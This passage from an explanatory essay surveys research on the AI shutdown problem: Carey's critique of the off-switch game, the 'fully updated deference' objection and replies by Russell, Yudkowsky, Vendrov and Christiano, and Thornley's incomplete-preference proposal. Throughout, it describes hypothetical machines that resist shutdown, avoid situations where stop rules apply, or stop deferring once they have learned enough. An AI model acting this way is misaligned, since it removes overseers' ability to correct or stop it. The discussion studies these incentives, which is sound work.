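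If the machine instead has a built-in rule to stop when told to, she can recommend the safe action and order a shutdown if the machine ignores her. This yields 1 in the 90% of cases without the fault and 0 in the rest, or 0.9 on average. The rule protects her only if the machine can't choose to avoid situations where the rule applies. Carey tried several adjustments to the machine's rewards and found none that reliably prevented it from doing so.

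The theorems about deference don't cover Carey's example, because they assume the machine's probabilities are correct. A supporter could reply that a well-designed machine would also give some probability to a sign error. Carey answers that the machine would then have to be uncertain about everything that could matter, which is far too much to compute. In Carey's view, a shutdown button is for when every other safeguard has failed, so it should depend on as little as possible, ideally one small component that engineers can verify. A car's brake pedal works in roughly this way. Pressing it stops the car whatever the pedestrian detector reports, rather than being weighed as one more piece of evidence about the road.

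The *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes a debate over whether the disobedience produced by uncertainty about values is desirable, as Milli and colleagues hold, or a flaw, as Carey holds. The two views apply to different cases, because disobedience helps when the machine's model is better than the human's judgement, and Carey considers a machine whose model is worse.

### Fully updated deference

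The off-switch game also assumes that the robot can learn about $U$ only from the human's decision about the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this an important limitation. If the robot had other sources of information, it might do better to stay on, learn from them, and then decide for itself. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute developed this into a general objection called the *problem of fully updated deference*.

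Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates the question with a machine that gives equal odds to three theories of what people want: blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. Suppose that fully satisfying people's actual preference is worth 1, and that people would achieve 0.6 without the machine. If the machine picks a theory and acts on it, the expected value is 1/3. If it lets people switch it off, the expected value is 0.6, so it defers when those are the only options. But if it can first find out which theory is true and then act, the expected value is nearly 1, so it does not defer.

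The people had authority over the machine only because they had information it lacked. Once the machine has learned that information, it no longer has a reason to defer. It may lose that reason even before then, because the prospect of learning the information later can already make staying on worth more than 0.6.

A designer might try to give the machine doubt that never goes away. Suppose no possible observation could change its probabilities $p_i$ for the rival utility functions $u_i$. It then values every outcome $x$ at

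$$\sum_i p_i\,u_i(x),$$

and since the $p_i$ are constants, this sum is a single fixed utility function. The machine behaves exactly as if its designer had given it that function from the start, with the usual reason to avoid shutdown. Supporters of assistance games accept this step. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues themselves note that a machine which can't learn more about its reward can replace its uncertainty with the average and behave no differently.

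Uncertainty about values also gives a system no reason to defer to people if nothing they do is evidence about which theory is true, because their attempt to switch it off wouldn't be evidence either.

So the machine defers only if it thinks human behaviour carries information about its goal, and it can then collect that information. A designer could look for a case where behaviour is too ambiguous to settle what the goal is, but people would still do fairly well by every remaining theory of it. According to the objection, though, a very capable machine could probably find a plan that does even better by all of those theories.

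None of this would matter if the machine ended up with the right goal, but the objection concerns a machine whose theories all leave out what people really want. Such a machine may correctly learn that red is people's favourite colour and then make red paperclips with great confidence. The machine with two false hypotheses about the novelist was a small example of this.

### The replies

In an exchange that Astral Codex Ten published, Russell replied that a machine could become certain of such a bad goal only if its designers had given every better theory a probability of zero. With a broad prior, he said, it would act cautiously, ask permission and keep learning. Because "keep observing" is itself an action, the machine should announce that it plans to do so and wait for approval, unless it is certain what the human will decide.

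Russell is right about this within the off-switch game, because the theorem applies to any action. But the theorem assumes a human who doesn't err and a machine whose probabilities are correct. Yudkowsky replied that a machine stops exploring when more evidence is no longer worth the effort, which can happen long before it is certain. Yudkowsky's side also expects that, for any learning rule people now know how to write, the average utility function would be far from human values when the machine stops exploring.

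Ivan Vendrov replies to the objection that the fault lies in the prior. The original example assigns zero probability to the true human utility function, and every supporter of value uncertainty would agree that such a design fails. Vendrov therefore supposes that the truth is among the machine's theories. If the machine still resists shutdown because it expects to serve people better by staying on, it may be right, in which case shutting it down would be a mistake by people's own standards. Otherwise it has a false belief, perhaps because of a programming error, or because developers select systems for getting things done rather than for believing what is true. Those are serious problems, but Vendrov thinks they have little to do with updating. He doesn't conclude that value uncertainty works, since a prior broad enough to include the truth may be impossible to use in practice.

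Vendrov's reply mostly moves the problem to the machine's learning procedure. Christiano explains that many researchers hoped developers could get a correctable machine's values wrong and repair them afterwards. The objection shows that uncertainty can't provide this, because the machine remains correctable in the long run only if its learning procedure would have reached the right values anyway. Christiano considers that procedure the hard part, as in his easy goal inference problem.

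Christiano also describes Russell's position as he understood it from a conversation between them. Russell accepts that inferring human goals may be hard even with unlimited data and computing power, but thinks cognitive science might keep pace with AI, so that at each stage people would be happy for machines to act on the best current guess about human values. Christiano finds this mostly plausible for a short period, or if AI systems do much of the cognitive science.

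He hopes instead that a machine could learn that its users want to be able to correct it, much as an assistant can learn that the novelist likes to approve every email. He thinks this is plausible, and such a machine would accept correction because its users want it to, however sure it was about everything else. He also doubts that uncertainty would prevent the worst outcomes, since even a machine that was unsure about much of what people want would know that they don't want to be killed.

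### Reasons to stop that don't depend on doubt

Other researchers have tried to design machines that allow shutdown even when certain of their goals. The philosopher Elliott Thornley starts from the small-improvement argument. If a machine with complete preferences were exactly indifferent between stopping now and carrying on, any slight gain from carrying on would give it a reason to resist shutdown.

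In 2025 Thornley proposed giving machines incomplete preferences instead. The machine would prefer one course of events to another only if both lasted equally long before shutdown. It would have no preference between a shorter one and a longer one, just as the novelist has none between her job and a year of writing. She would prefer the job if the school offered her enough money, but no improvement, however large, would give the machine a preference. Thornley shows that, under some further conditions, such a machine acts as if it couldn't affect when it will be shut down, so it won't give anything up to delay shutdown. As *The Veto Variable* notes, this requires no uncertainty about the objective. In theory it would work even for a machine whose only goal was making paperclips.

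Cullen and colleagues used this design to train simple agents to collect coins on a grid, and the agents came close to the intended behaviour. Thorstad (2026) objects in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that the design makes machines less useful. In one example, an agent has two moves but can gain three more by pressing a button that delays shutdown. An ordinary agent presses it and collects both coins. An agent with Thornley's preferences does so only half the time, even if the longer game offers a thousand coins.

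Benavoli and colleagues instead propose that the machine rank its options first by whether they comply with the shutdown instruction, and consider the task only to break ties. No amount of success at the task can then outweigh disobedience. They concede that this ordering would be hard for a machine to learn from data on people's preferences.

Thorstad also doubts that the problem is as hard as Thornley's theorems suggest, because they describe what a machine prefers before anyone has asked it to stop. A dog that would rather eat something from the pavement may still drop it when told to. An urgent request to stop should likewise make a machine think a catastrophe is more likely, and a machine that cares about people's preferences has a further reason to comply. This reasoning has the same weakness as the off-switch game, which uses it too, because the force of the request depends on how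 the machine interprets it. Rob lowered his estimate sharply when Alice said "no", but he still booked the hotel. Thorstad can fairly reply that failing to do everything people want is very different from ignoring an emphatic warning of disaster, and that anyone who expects a machine to ignore such a warning needs to argue for it.

### Whether temporary deference is enough

A car that is unsure what it is seeing should slow down or hand over to the driver until it is sure. A system that treats uncertainty about human values the same way will, by design, defer to people only while they can still tell it something useful.

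Russell can accept this because he expects the machine, as its doubt shrinks, to settle on the true values or something close to them. He argues that if its final utility function were 0.1% off, and people got 99.9% of what they could have had, they would still do far better than by their own efforts. Yudkowsky doesn't expect the machine to get that close. He adds that even a learning rule that worked perfectly would make the machine safe but not correctable, so if its designers had left out one line of code, it wouldn't let them add it.

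Part of this disagreement is about what "0.1% off" measures. Russell measures the error by how much people lose when the machine optimizes the wrong function, so a 0.1% error is a small loss by definition. But a function can be right about 999 of the thousand things people care about and still lead to a very bad result, if the machine gives up the last one entirely for small gains in the others. The news summaries that lost their numbers are a mild example. Whether near misses are usually mild or severe is an open question, and the off-switch game can't settle it because the game has only one action to judge.

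Carey and Neth reject temporary deference for a different reason, which holds even if small errors do little harm. They want people to be able to stop a machine whose prior or reward function is wrong, and the machine can't be relied on to recognise the error. Someone who is confident that the designers will get the prior approximately right has less need for that guarantee.

The remaining premise concerns whether developers can find errors before the machine stops deferring. Engineers can test a pedestrian detector against thousands of labelled shapes before they let a car drive without a human ready to take over. If developers could test a machine's account of what humans want as thoroughly before it stopped deferring, they would probably find Yudkowsky's missing line of code. At present they can check the account mainly against more human behaviour, and a machine with the wrong account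 may still predict that behaviour very well.
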